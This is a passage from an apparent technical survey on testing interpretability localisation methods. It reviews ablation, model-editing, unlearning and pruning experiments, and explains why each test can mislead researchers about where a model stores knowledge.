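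This check covers only what the heatmap marked. In the 62% of scans where neither replacement had much effect, the transformer may have relied on the muscle around the ventricle, or on evidence spread so widely that enough remained after replacing one region. Han and Kim acknowledge that a model would seem not to use the ventricle if it got equivalent information from the surrounding muscle.

In one experiment, replacing the ventricle only in the two frames that the experts had traced moved the transformer's estimate slightly less than replacing the control region did (0.0173 against 0.0182, on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither region seemed to matter in 95% of scans. But the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, and because of this redundancy, the test can't establish that the model ignores it. Using an expert's region removes the method's influence over what to ablate, but the researcher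 still has to remove every copy of the evidence.

### Whether knowing the location helps to change a model

Usefulness is another possible reference. If a method has found the weights that store a fact, editing those weights should change the fact more easily than editing others. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, the noise-based method that Li and Janson compared with their own in GPT-2 XL. They then tried an editing method called ROME at each of nine layers to make the model give a false answer.

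At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, editing success correlated slightly negatively with the tracing result (−0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. However, the edits achieved over 96% of the maximum possible change on average in every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain.

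A successful edit doesn't confirm where a model stores a fact. Suppose layer 3 adds 4 to a model's preference for "France" over "Italy" and layer 9 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 9 contribute −10 lowers the total to −6, and the model now answers "Italy". A researcher who edited only layer 9 could mistake this for evidence that the fact was stored there, although layer 9 contributed nothing to the original answer.

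Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks closer to what tracing measures. In the closest one, the edit had to restore the right answer from a noisy prompt. Success on this task was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. Tracing may therefore correctly identify where information passes through the model without showing where to change it.

Removing knowledge from a model raises the same problem. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test the usual assumption that changing specific weights is an effective way to make a model forget, and concluded that it doesn't hold.

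In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose where each model would store the knowledge before training it on the data, so they did not need a second attribution method as the reference. They trained language models with one and seven billion weights on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used existing methods to remove the details of three groups and checked which weights had changed.

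In the smaller model, a method called SimNPO suppressed the email addresses almost as well as an *oracle* that was given the right weights and changed only those. But SimNPO's changes hardly distinguished the right weights from the others, with an AUC of 0.515 against 0.915 for the oracle. Two methods that try to locate knowledge before removing it were no more precise. SimNPO would have seemed to locate the addresses if the test had covered only the model's answers.

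The location did matter when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the addresses by training the models on other people's details, and the oracle's model leaked the fewest. For phone and driver's licence numbers, though, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, so precise changes aren't always necessary. The planted location is also artificial, because ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to a random scatter of weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localised.

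Other recent results are more favourable to localisation. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) locates weight vectors that seem to encode particular concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, but ablating them removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover by adversarial prompting. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons gave better edits than methods based on causal tracing, which often changed similar but unrelated facts too. Comparing complete editing methods can't by itself show that localisation caused the improvement, so the paper also tests its method without the localisation step.

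*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) offers one explanation for the mixed record: a circuit can move while researchers train the model to change it. The paper argues that factual knowledge depends mostly on MLP layers, whose circuits tend to stay in place. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence depend more on attention heads, whose circuits move more easily. A location can therefore be correct when the researcher finds it and out of date by the end of training.

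### Pruning and fine-tuning as tests of a circuit

Pruning seems a natural test of an importance score, because removing the unimportant parts should do little harm. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which describes the CircuitKIT package, removed the lowest-ranked 30% of attention heads and MLP blocks from a Llama model with three billion weights. They then measured how much of its accuracy on yes-or-no questions survived:

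| Source of the ranking | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Taylor, a standard pruning score based on slopes | 102.7% |
| IBCircuit, which learns which parts to keep | 98.6% |
| EAP | 86.6% |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% |
| Random | 51.9% |
| CD-T, which traces contributions through the layers | 50.2% |

The best circuit method did nearly as well as the standard score, but the worst did no better than chance. Across ten rankings, those with higher faithfulness scores tended to keep less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). The faithfulness test replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from contrasting prompts, while pruning set the removed parts to zero, so a circuit could do well under one and badly under the other.

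The correlation comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues report that its sign changes between tasks. The original model was right 75.5% of the time, so a pruned model that keeps half of that accuracy is right about 38% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Several of the pruned models had therefore broken down completely, so differences between their scores mean little.

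When Seth and colleagues stored the less important parts at lower numerical precision instead of removing them, the same faithfulness score didn't significantly predict accuracy (0.23). A score based on setting parts to zero did (0.73), though with only nine rankings. A circuit that is useful for one kind of change to a model may therefore not be useful for another.

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned circuits and random selections of weights, and across 16 combinations of ranking and model, the circuits had no advantage in accuracy. In one test, they used 500 questions to train only the 30% of the same Llama model that IBCircuit ranked highest. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 69.7%, and perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) rose from 11.05 to 12.1. Training all the weights gave an accuracy of 67.7% and a perplexity of 14.2, while training a random 30% gave 66.7% and 11.7. Without the random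 comparison, the circuit would have seemed to identify the right weights to train. Freezing 70% of the weights protected the model's other abilities, regardless of which 70% they froze.
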